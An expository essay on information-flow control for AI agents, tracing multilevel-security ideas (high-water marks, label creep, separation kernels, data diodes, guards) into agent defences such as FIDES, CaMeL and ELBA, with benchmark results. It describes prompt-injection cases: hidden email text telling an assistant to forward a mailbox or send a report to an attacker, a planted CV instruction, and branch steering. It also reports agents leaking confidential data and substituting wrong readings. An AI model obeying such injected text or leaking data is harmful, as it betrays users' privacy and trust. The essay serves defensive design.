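Two months after Muse's launch, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described posts by Meta staff about chats that seemed meant for other people. Some employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Muse had read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and posted bank balances, and that Meta called these isolated incidents. This evidence is weaker than Robb's case because Muse also made up information about purchases, so a stray message could have been invented rather than taken from another user's data.

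Nobody has measured how often agents leak data in daily use, but two tests suggest that models are poor at judging what to withhold. Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, tested five models by giving agents simulated business tasks and permission to publish outside the company. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes research in which workplace agents shared data inappropriately in up to 51% of cases and more capable models leaked more. The rate in daily use also depends on how often an agent has confidential material in its context when it writes to somebody outside.

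Microsoft 365 lets a company mark an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. On 21 January 2026 customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces this to a coding error. The labels were correct and the policy was in place, but the software did not apply them to two folders, Sent Items and Drafts.

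Microsoft issued a notice on 3 February and later deployed a fix worldwide. It told CyberGuy, whose article WFMD carried, that the emails were ones the user had written. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports and criticises Microsoft's claim that nobody saw anything they were not already authorised to see. If that claim is right, no data reached a less private domain. But the policy was meant to keep the text out of Copilot's context, and once there, the text could have ended up in a draft addressed to someone else.

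Even without the error, a label's effect depends on the app. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft's documentation, according to which a label may exclude a file from Copilot in certain Office apps but leave it available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat.

### Spans, exits and controls

For each case, the table gives a control that would have worked even if the model had made the same choice.

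| Case | Span: most private read → least private written | Exit | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Company email and files → any web server | Address of a link or image | Never display a link or load an image whose address the model wrote |
| Notion 3.0, 2025 | Private workspace → any web server | Address opened by the search tool | No web access once private pages are in the context |
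| GitHub MCP, 2025, and GitLost, 2026 | Private repository → public repository | Public pull request or comment | Access token for one repository only |
| PixelLeak, 2026 | Internal screens → public repository | Screenshots in a public repository | Agent credentials that work only for the company's private repositories |
| Muse and the keyboard buyer, 2026 | Seller's home address → a stranger | Marketplace message | Seller's approval before the address goes out |
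| Copilot and labelled email, 2026 | Confidential email → its own author (no known gap) | None known | Label check on every folder before text enters the context |

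## Labelling what is in a shared context

A rule such as "no web access once private pages are in the context" needs software that keeps track of what an agent has read. Early secure computers did this for programs with a high-water mark. A program starts with a low label, and each time it reads something, its label rises to the lowest one that dominates both its old label and the label of what it read. Mathematicians call this the join and write it ⊔. When subject *s* reads object *o*,

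λ(*s*) ← λ(*s*) ⊔ λ(*o*),

and whatever *s* writes afterwards takes the label λ(*s*). For categories, the join is simply the union of the two sets. The rule is the secrecy counterpart of Biba's low-water-mark policy, and it spares users from choosing a program's label before they know what it will read.

ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system for IBM's 360 computers, used a high-water mark in the late 1960s, before Bell and LaPadula wrote their first report. Williams credits it as the first design to reflect the ordering of security levels. He also points out that in most such schemes the changing label can itself leak information. A hostile program could read a Secret file to signal a one and not read it to signal a zero, and anyone who could see the program's label could read the message.

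Compartmented Mode Workstations, designed in the 1980s for people who handled many kinds of intelligence at one desk, gave each file two labels. The sensitivity label is set to the level at which the user logged in and never changes. The information label starts at the lowest level and floats up as material is added. If an analyst logged in at Secret starts a memo and pastes in a Confidential paragraph, the information label rises from Unclassified to Confidential while the sensitivity label stays at Secret. Only the sensitivity label controls access, so a program that tampers with the information label can make it wrong but cannot open a forbidden file. The information label still helps someone decide whether to downgrade the memo, because the sensitivity label may be much higher than the memo's contents require.

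### Two clients in one context

Suppose a law firm's agent reads a file with the label {A}, for client A, and then one with the label {B}, for client B. Its context now has the label {A, B}, and it may write only to places whose labels include both clients. Neither file's label does, so the agent can no longer write to either file, even to correct a spelling mistake. It can still write an internal memo for lawyers who work for both clients.

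Ten clients give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labels, each a set of categories. An agent that has read the files of *k* clients may write to 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ of these labels, which is 512 after one client, 256 after two and one after all ten. If the agent starts the day by reading the whole firm's diary, it is limited to that one label before it does any other work.

A fresh context for each client avoids the problem, unless the task needs both files. The firm may also want to forbid some combinations outright. Williams shows how to do this with floating labels, using a British stock exchange rule known as the Chinese Wall. An analyst's label starts empty and gains a category for each company whose inside information the analyst reads. The system refuses any read that would put two companies from the same industry into the label. A law firm could likewise stop its agent from opening a file about client A's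 opponent once the agent has read A's own file. Refusing the read early wastes less work than blocking the finished letter.

### Label creep and the growing trusted base

On working systems, labels tended to rise and stay high, which researchers call label creep. New files took the highest label that any input might have had, so harmless material became classified. A program could also lose access to its own temporary files in the middle of a job, because its label had risen since it created them. Developers had to rewrite many applications to cope with this.

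Some components collected so many categories that no single user had clearance for them all. Builders got them working again by moving them into the trusted computing base, where the flow rules no longer applied. Over time the trusted base grew to include utilities, windowing software and databases, which made evaluation more expensive and its results less convincing. The number of labels made matters worse. Williams mentions applications with thousands of categories and complicated rules for combining markings.

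An agent's developer will face the same temptation. If label checks keep blocking useful calls, the quickest fix is to exempt the agent from them, but the agent must then be trusted again across its full range of security levels.

### Containers and their parts

The Secure Military Message System, designed in the 1980s, labelled a container, such as a message, separately from the items inside it. As Williams describes it, only programs at the container's level could read the container, except for certain trusted programs permitted to extract single items. A container could need a higher label than anything in it. For example, each soldier's location may be unclassified while the number of troops in an area is secret, and a complete list of locations reveals that number.

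An agent's context is a container of this kind, and the software around the model has a record of where each part came from. If the software copies one part out unchanged, the copy's text needs only that part's label. The law firm's agent could return client A's own letter to client A even with client B's file also in the context.

This stops working when the model writes something new, because nobody can say with certainty which parts of the context influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through models an open problem and says that, for now, developers can only assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Taking the join of the labels in this way is safe, but it brings back label creep.

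Several recent systems are built this way despite that drawback. *Flowsh* (2026) is a command shell for agents that joins the label of the agent's context with the labels of everything a command reads, and applies the result to all the command's output. It stores labels with files, so an agent that opens a file later inherits its label. *SPA* (2026) also carries labels from one request to the next in agents with memory. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent has a floating "current label" and loses privileges when it reads untrusted data, much as David C recommended.

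In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much a better arrangement of agents can slow label creep. They simulated groups of agents that divided up tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. An agent that received sensitive data kept the high label from then on. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under it.

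Label creep was worse when messages passed through intermediaries, because each intermediary picked up the label too. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the loss, compared with direct links between the agents that needed them. Using more agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but more agents also meant more links to monitor, and no arrangement removed the loss. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents need some way to lower labels as well. The simulation used no language models and counted calls at a high label, some of which a real policy would allow, so it is more useful for comparing layouts than for predicting how many tasks would fail.

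### FIDES

A developer can also keep sensitive material out of the context until the model needs it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system called FIDES that does this.

FIDES gives each piece of data two marks: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. A combination of two pieces is untrusted if either piece is, and its readers are the people who could read both. If Ann, a lawyer, shares one file with client A and another with client B, a text based on both has the readers

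{Ann, A} ∩ {Ann, B} = {Ann}.

This is the two-client example in terms of readers, where each new source can remove readers but never add any.

Before each tool call, software outside the model compares these labels with a policy for that tool. For an action with serious effects, such as a payment, the policy can require that no untrusted data influenced the call or its details. For a message, it can require that everyone receiving it is allowed to read its contents. If the check fails, the call does not run, but the agent can try another way to do the task.

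With these two steps alone, an agent that read one email from a stranger would lose access to most of its tools. FIDES therefore stores any result that would raise the context's label in a variable, and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague. The model requests the emails, receives a name such as "#read_emails_0", and puts that name into the call that sends the message. The software replaces the name with the emails' text when it makes the call. The emails never enter the context, so a hidden instruction in them cannot change what the agent does next. They keep their label, so the software can still check whether the colleague may read them.

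Some tasks require the agent to know what an email contains. It can query a second model, which reads the variable but has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. For example, the agent asks whether any email requests a meeting and reads the one-word answer. If the answer is yes, the second model puts the date and names into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

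The answer still depends on untrusted text, so FIDES records the answer's type in the label. A policy may then reject free text but accept a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. This is a small downgrade, and the developer has to decide in advance that it is acceptable. The second model can also be manipulated, for example by an email that causes it to write an empty summary. CaMeL and other designs take this division of work further.

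Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secret parts, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took on *d*₁. Writing =ₗ for "has the same public parts", the property is

*d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ ⟹ *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂).

The property means that if the agent had taken the same steps with different secrets, nothing public would have changed. It does not cover the choice of steps, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from that choice. Preventing this would in effect require forbidding every public write after a secret read.

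Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o without policy checks, they counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent and 21 on FIDES, leaving out cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent, so the variables then mainly affected how much work the agent could still do. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

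| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o also handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's result in travel rose to 68%, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Other failures will remain however good the model is, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

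The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a company would have no such list of attacked fields. The tested version also created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and left out the fixed answer forms. The results therefore do not show how well FIDES would serve an agent with two clients' files, both trusted. The agent could forward either file to its owner, but only Ann would be allowed to read a comparison of the two, so telling either client the result would need a downgrade.

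### Keeping only the labels that mattered

An agent often reads more than it uses. If the law firm's agent opens client B's file by mistake and then writes to client A about A's own lease, putting B's label on the letter is needlessly strict. Several groups have tried to work out which inputs influenced an output, so they can drop the labels of the rest.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this by running the model again on less material. The model first produces an answer *y* to a prompt *x* from the full context *C*. For a less restrictive label *L*′, the method keeps only the documents at or below that label, written *C*|*L*′, and tests whether

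*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*|*L*′) ≤ λ.

Here *U* measures how well the model predicts the answer from the given documents, and λ (no longer a label) is the loss the developer will tolerate. If the smaller context passes, the model writes a new answer from it, and the system returns that answer with the label *L*′.

This last step makes the method fairly safe because the model never saw the dropped documents when it wrote the final answer, so it could not copy from them. They can affect only the decision to drop them, which leaks very little. The search assumes that extra documents never make the prediction worse. This is sometimes false, but the only consequence is that the search misses a better label. The search found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets. It is practical where there are few labels, such as secret and public, but with a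 label for each of ten clients it might have to try hundreds of combinations. If the answer needs both clients' files, it keeps both labels.

*GIF* estimates influence without writing a new answer. In this method, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) take one passage of the context and calculate how far small changes in its numerical representation would shift the model's probabilities for the next word. If the matrix *M* describes those shifts and τ is the size of the changes, the passage's score is

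½ log det(*I* + τ*M*).

In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction for a hiring agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. That instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's own instructions and 16 for the rest of the context. On three benchmarks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows and consistently beat RTBAS, an earlier method that uses the model's attention weights.

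A computer-checked proof shows that the score does not understate the flow, but only for very small changes around one particular prompt. A file can still score low when the agent's answer reveals something in it. Suppose the agent reads B's file and reports "no conflict". Slightly different wording might leave that answer unchanged, so the file would score low. But a different file would have produced "conflict", so the answer reveals a fact about B. This is consistent with the mathematics, since *M* shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its next word.

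Removing inputs one at a time can fail too. If two documents contain the same secret, the model can still reveal it when either one is removed, so a test that removes each in turn would clear them both. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this error because their final answer comes only from the documents that remain. *Sightline* (2026) warns that any method that discards labels may miss a flow, and that users can rely on such a method only if it comes with a stated miss rate. Even a low average miss rate gives limited assurance against an attacker who can keep trying until a passage scores low.

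### Who assigns the first labels

All these methods start from labels supplied by someone else. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. This is safe, but a single unlabelled document then restricts the whole context. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lets the person the data concerns register it by hand, or infers labels from the tool that supplied the data or from existing access lists. FIDES inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, though its designers note that someone may have shared the email more widely.

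Microsoft has since begun to put such labels into products. Its *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, and in GitHub's MCP server. The server marks anything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and anything from a private one as private and trusted. These labels would have stopped the 2025 attack in which an issue in a public repository made an agent publish private code. The server assigns them without any work from the user, but it bases them on the repository rather than on the text itself. If an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server marks any instruction hidden in it as trusted. The agent's checks also do not yet cover every tool, or any server other than GitHub's.

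The user's own request raises a similar problem, because FIDES treats it as trusted and public unless the developer chooses otherwise. If the payroll officer pastes a salary into the request, the policy will let the agent send that salary anywhere.

Policy writers can also infer too much from a correct label. Microsoft's sample rule for posting in a Teams channel allows any message that the agent composed in a trusted context, even if some members of the channel have no right to see the contents. The reasoning is that without untrusted text there can be no prompt injection, so the release must be deliberate. But the PixelLeak agents published internal screenshots when no attacker was involved and nobody had asked them to make anything public. A rule that always checked whether every recipient was allowed to read the contents would have caught these releases.

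Some information has no correct fixed label. Williams gives the example of a ship whose position is unclassified in an American port but classified fifty miles from Tripoli. People notice when a label is too high because it stops someone's work, but no later check catches a label that is too low. Each summary the agent writes from that document inherits the mistake, and keeps it even if someone later corrects the original.

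## Splitting the work among parts that each see one domain

When an agent reads two domains in one context, its developer has to track labels, handle label creep and decide what to downgrade. The developer can avoid most of this by keeping the domains apart from the start. Governments slowly adopted the same approach with computers. The US Defense Department spent several billion dollars on multilevel security research between about 1980 and 2005, but most government systems today run at a single level, and the multilevel equipment still in use mostly connects them.

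### System high and multiple single-level machines

Landwehr lists the modes in which American officials could approve a computer for classified work in 1981. In dedicated mode, every user is cleared for everything on the machine and needs to know all of it. In system-high mode, every user is cleared for the most secret information on the machine, but some may not need to know everything there. In multilevel mode, some users are not cleared for some of the files, and the operating system has to keep them out of those files. Controlled mode also allows such users but does not rely mainly on the operating system to keep them out.

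System high removes the operating system's hardest job, because a Trojan horse on the machine has no uncleared user to leak to. But everything on the machine is treated as top-level, so even an unclassified document needs a review before it can leave. ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system that introduced the high-water mark, was approved only for system-high operation.

The United States now has one network for Secret material, another for Top Secret, and others for unclassified work. Someone who needs several of them uses a separate single-level machine for each, with a switch that moves one keyboard, screen and mouse between them. Falling hardware prices made this affordable. Some installations also let a user on a high network view websites on a lower one, clicking links but not typing. That prevents careless pasting, but a hostile program could still send a message by choosing which links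 to click.

### Separation kernels

An aircraft or a radio may have no room for a computer per level. In 1981 John Rushby proposed the separation kernel, a small layer of software that makes one processor behave like several separate machines, joined only by connections that the designer has listed. Engineers later built an architecture on this idea and named it MILS, for multiple independent levels of security. The kernel has no rules about Secret or Top Secret. It only enforces the list of partitions and connections, and it must provide:

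- **Data isolation:** a program in one partition cannot read or change another partition's memory.
- **Control of information flow:** partitions communicate only over the listed connections, and only in the listed direction.
- **Cleaning between turns:** when the processor switches partitions, the kernel clears whatever the last program left in shared hardware.
- **Fault isolation:** a crash in one partition does not bring down the others.

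The kernel must meet much the same requirements as Anderson's reference monitor. Because it does so little, it may need only a few thousand lines of code, which is few enough to evaluate.

MILS still needs trusted subjects. A program that turns Secret reports into unclassified ones, for example, has to read high and write low. The designer gives it its own partition between the Secret and unclassified partitions, and the kernel ensures that information can pass between those two only through that program. Evaluators can then concentrate on whether the program converts the reports correctly.

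### Data diodes and the NRL Pump

A one-way link from a low network to a high one preserves secrecy, because information may move in that direction. A data diode is a device that allows flow in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter on the low side and only a receiver on the high side, so no software fault can send anything back. The drawback is that the low side never learns whether its data arrived, even if operators send each file several times.

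Ordinary networks deal with this by having the receiver acknowledge each message and the sender resend any that go unacknowledged. Here the acknowledgements would have to travel from high to low, and even an empty one carries information in its timing. A Trojan horse on the high side could leak a secret file to a partner on the low side by delaying each acknowledgement one second for a zero and two seconds for a one.

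The US Naval Research Laboratory designed the NRL Pump to deliver messages reliably without opening such a wide channel. The Pump stores each message from the low side in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself. It then passes the message to the high side and deletes its copy once the high side confirms receipt. It does not forward the high side's acknowledgements to the low side.

The Pump delays each acknowledgement by a random time whose average follows the high side's recent response times. If it acknowledged messages immediately, the low side could send faster than the high side reads and fill the buffer. The low side would then have to wait, and a Trojan horse on the high side could signal to it by reading quickly or slowly. The delays slow the low side to a pace the high side can match, so the buffer seldom fills, and one deliberately late response makes little difference to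 what the low side sees. A small covert channel remains because the average must depend on the high side's behaviour.

### What separation cost

The Royal Air Force's Logistics Information Technology System (LITS) took ten years, from 1989 to 1999, and cost £500 million. It was supposed to manage stores at 80 bases, with jet fuel and boot polish at Restricted and items such as nuclear bombs at Secret. The builders used two databases with a pump between them. By the time they finished, the Cold War was over, officials had relaxed the classification rules, and almost everything still Secret was material that never changed, such as operating manuals. The RAF put that material on a CD and locked it in a safe, which left little reason for the two-level design. Changing requirements drove up the cost, so the £500 million is not the price of separation alone.

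Separation also blocks work that people want done. An intelligence agency that keeps its Top Secret compartments apart cannot build a search engine that covers all of them. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies relaxed many of their rules so that analysts could share more, and Edward Snowden was later able to take a huge collection of documents.

By 1981, Landwehr had seen that separating virtual machines hinders users who have to communicate across levels. He thought it the best approach where users need only isolation, but added that "such isolation is rarely what is really needed". It also reduced performance. Early figures suggested that KVM/370, a secure system of this type, had about half the performance of the ordinary product. He also describes a military database that was unclassified in normal times but held some classified data in a crisis. Its users had to pay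 for a second system, try to add security to the first, or work by hand during the crisis.

### One agent per domain

Agents can be separated as machines are, by giving each domain its own agent with its own context and credentials. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives the example of a policy that starts one sub-agent per customer and lets it use only that customer's data. At the law firm, the agent for client A would hold credentials only for A's files. An instruction hidden in B's file could not make B's agent open A's files, and the firm would not need to track labels. A token for a single repository limits an agent in the same way, and would have stopped two of the GitHub leaks.

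A firm could also run an agent at system high. The agent would read every client's files but reply only to a lawyer cleared for all of them, who would decide what to pass on.

One-way links can also be used between agents. One agent could collect web pages in a folder, and the payroll assistant could read the folder without having any way to send data out, though it still must not change payroll records after reading the pages. But this creates a problem if the assistant needs a page that isn't in the folder, because its request to the web agent sends information from high to low. A network acknowledgement does this too, but a request is long enough to contain an entire salary.

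If the law firm wants to compare A's lease with B's, some component has to read both. A coordinating model that receives a report from each client's agent again holds both domains in a single context.

### The dual-model pattern

Another design divides the work by trust. Willison (2023) proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before Microsoft's FIDES used a similar arrangement. A privileged model takes the user's request, makes decisions and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

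As in FIDES, the privileged model refers to untrusted text only by variable name. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller stores the email as $VAR1, gives it to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2, without reading the email or the summary. It may read the quarantined model's answers only if the controller can check them against a fixed set of categories.

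In integrity terms, the privileged model reads only reliable material, and the quarantined model writes only to variables treated as unreliable. The exemption belongs to the controller, which, like the print server, is fixed code. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

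Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more basic gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without having read the attacker's text.

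### CaMeL: a written plan with permissions on every value

DeepMind's answer, published in 2025, was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The designers call these tags capabilities, though they are closer to labels than to Hardy's unforgeable tokens.

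Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives a sample program for a reminder to Bob. Adapted to the request "find the address in this email and send the report there", it would look roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email,
                                answer_type=EmailAddress)
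report  = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

The task then runs as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outside sender.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter checks that the answer has the form of an address and, because it was derived from the email, tags it as untrusted too.
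4. The interpreter fetches the report and tags it with the people who may read it, here the company's staff.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that run at the moment of the call. In Willison's example, the policy lets the message go if the recipient is one the user already trusts, and otherwise the system can ask the user. A stricter policy could also require that the recipient be among the report's permitted readers.

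Suppose the email contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox and to send the report to Eve. The mailbox is safe because no line of the program forwards it. But the quarantined model may return Eve's address, which has the right form, and whether the report is sent then depends on the policy. If Eve is a colleague who is allowed to read the report, the interpreter sends it to her. If she is a stranger, the interpreter stops and prompts the user. It would do the same for the genuine address if the user had never written to it before, so the user has to tell the two apart.

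Much of the security therefore depends on policies that somebody has to write and keep up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this and warns that people who are asked too many questions may start approving everything. The division also helps keep data secret. The planner sees only the request, so a company could rent a powerful model for planning and use a smaller one on its own machines to read the data, without the data ever reaching the larger model's provider.

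### ELBA: looking first, with fewer privileges afterwards

CaMeL's planner has to decide everything before the email is read. *Language-Based Agent Control* introduces ELBA, a system that lets an agent choose its next step after reading something, but takes away privileges once the agent has read untrusted text. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it may have on the outside world. Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if the policy does not allow its type. The same restrictions apply to any agent that an approved program starts.

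ELBA's floating label comes from LIO, a Haskell library. After the agent reads a page from an unknown site, LIO blocks any write that requires the user's authority. The agent may then lack permissions it still needs, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy.

To find the address for the report, the main agent would start a sub-agent to read the email in a sealed sub-computation, so that only the sub-agent's label falls. The sub-agent returns the address as a sealed value, which the main agent can pass to the sending tool but cannot open without lowering its own label. The sending tool then checks the label, much as CaMeL's interpreter does.

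Unlike the quarantined model in CaMeL, the sub-agent can still use any tool that its lowered label permits. If the email says the address is in an earlier message, the sub-agent can find that message. CaMeL's planner would have had to plan for this step in advance.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

ELBA's designers compared it with CaMeL on the Slack part of AgentDojo, the benchmark used for FIDES. This part has 21 ordinary tasks and 5 attack goals, which make 105 pairs. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed without an attack.

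| Model | CaMeL, no policies | ELBA, no policies | CaMeL, policies | ELBA, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 14 | 4 | 8 |

With 21 tasks, the gap between 9 and 6 could be chance. But with policies on and attacks present, ELBA completed between 40 and 52 of the 105 pairs and CaMeL between 22 and 30, a difference too large to be chance. Some of that difference may come from the policies, since ELBA's designers wrote a new kind of policy for their own system. ELBA also took about three times as long, because it calls the model again after reading. For both systems, switching on the policies reduced task completion far more than anything else in the table. CaMeL lost about two-thirds of the tasks it could complete without them.

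The benchmark's fixed attacks no longer test security well, because every model resisted all of them under both systems, even without policies. ELBA's designers therefore simulated the worst case by forcing any sub-agent that read an injected instruction to carry it out. Without policies, between 15% and 42% of 735 attempts succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded, and the agents still completed 40% to 48% of the users' tasks. CaMeL was not tested this way, but its quarantined model has no tools for carrying out an attacker's instructions.

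In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the newest results for CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models. They used no policies, so their figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
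|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to another. A modified version that sends such text between agents as separate variables stopped them all. The low figures for the newest models without CaMeL reflect the particular attacks used, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model tested.

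They measured how much the defenses reduced task success on AssetOpsBench, which has a team of agents work on industrial equipment data. They removed the impossible tasks, which left 112. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. The modified version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models are evidently better at planning for data they haven't seen, but they still complete fewer tasks than they would without CaMeL.

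### When the next step depends on the data

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' requests by how much they leave open. "Pay Anna £50" specifies everything. "Pay this invoice" names the action but leaves the amount and the account to the document. "Do what my landlord's email asks" leaves even the action to the email. CaMeL can plan the first two because its program can contain a payment whose details are filled in later. For the landlord's email, the planner would have to write a program without knowing whether it should pay a bill, book a plumber or sign a form.

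These open requests are also the most dangerous for ordinary agents. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on open requests than on the other kinds. The user has told the agent to follow the text, so a hostile instruction in it looks like part of the task.

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the program was fixed before the data arrived. In some, only a tool's result showed that another action was needed. An ordinary agent could add a call at that point, but CaMeL could follow only the branches already in its program. The planner also writes code to process a tool's output before seeing how that output is laid out, so the researchers had to add a full description of what each tool returns.

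Fixing a software bug is a typical case. The agent runs a test, reads the error message and decides which file to open. A planner can write "open the file named in the error", but it can't plan for a message that points to a missing password or a fault in another team's service. Letting the planner read the message and plan again would restore the agent's usefulness, but would also let whoever wrote the message influence the new plan. Researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accept this loss. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

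### When the plan is fixed but the data is false

A fixed plan limits which actions an attacker can cause, but the attacker can still supply false details for them, such as Eve's address in place of the right one. The attacker can also choose which of the planned actions run. If the program pays an invoice when the supplier's email confirms delivery, a false confirmation triggers the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They do not count it as a breach of the plan, because the plan permitted the payment, but the company still loses the money.

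False data can do harm even without an attacker. In several of the AssetOpsBench runs, an agent that could not find readings for the requested machine or dates returned readings for a nearby machine or period instead. The coordinator's program was already written, so it used the data as if they were correct. A person reading the reply would probably have noticed the wrong dates.

CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to record what a value depends on. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter may keep "no" tagged as trusted, even though the email determined it. A policy that relies on the tag would then allow a value that an outsider had chosen. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit this finding to Garby, Gordon and Sands and acknowledge that their own version has the same fault.

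The text shown to the user can also leak data. Willison imagines a quarantined model that encodes private data as a string of seemingly meaningless characters and tells the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture of a monkey. The controller displays the message as planned, and the user leaks the data by following the instructions.

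## How a guard moves information between domains

Networks that each run at a single security level still have to exchange information. Users on a Secret network may need to send an unclassified order to a supplier or bring in a weather forecast from the internet. A guard is a device between two security domains that inspects, changes or blocks each item crossing between them. When it passes information to a lower level, it is a trusted subject that runs on its own machine.

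### The guards of 1981

Landwehr's 1981 review of secure systems describes the first guards. Logicon, a contractor, developed the original, ACCAT GUARD, for the Navy to link two databases or networks at different security levels. It was named after a command-and-control testbed. Human operators reviewed each request from the low database, then removed from the reply anything the low side should not see. A trusted process downgraded the rest. The developers specified that process in Gypsy, a language for writing a program together with statements of what it must do, so that software tools can help prove that the program satisfies them.

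ACCAT GUARD was supposed to run on KSOS, a secure operating system that imitated Unix. KSOS was slow, and the contract to develop it ended in December 1980. A prototype guard ran on unmodified Unix instead, while the Navy paid Logicon to look into building the guard directly on the KSOS kernel. LSI GUARD was an attempt to run ACCAT GUARD's functions directly on the hardware of a small computer, the LSI-11, with no kernel and with one operator instead of several.

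FORSCOM GUARD, which the Army tested, filtered traffic between several terminals and one host computer in the military's worldwide command-and-control system. A single operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. The program contained information about what users of that host were likely to be doing, so that it could filter more accurately. Logicon built it on standard Unix because KSOS was not ready, so anyone who could break Unix could get around the guard. It ran fast enough for the test, though some users complained.

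MITRE was planning two more guards that would need no operator: RAP GUARD for NASA's space shuttle planning, and KAIS GUARD for an air intelligence system in Korea. Each would serve one terminal and one host and keep track of the user's last command. A program can check the reply to an editing command because it has a predictable form, whereas a database query might return almost anything.

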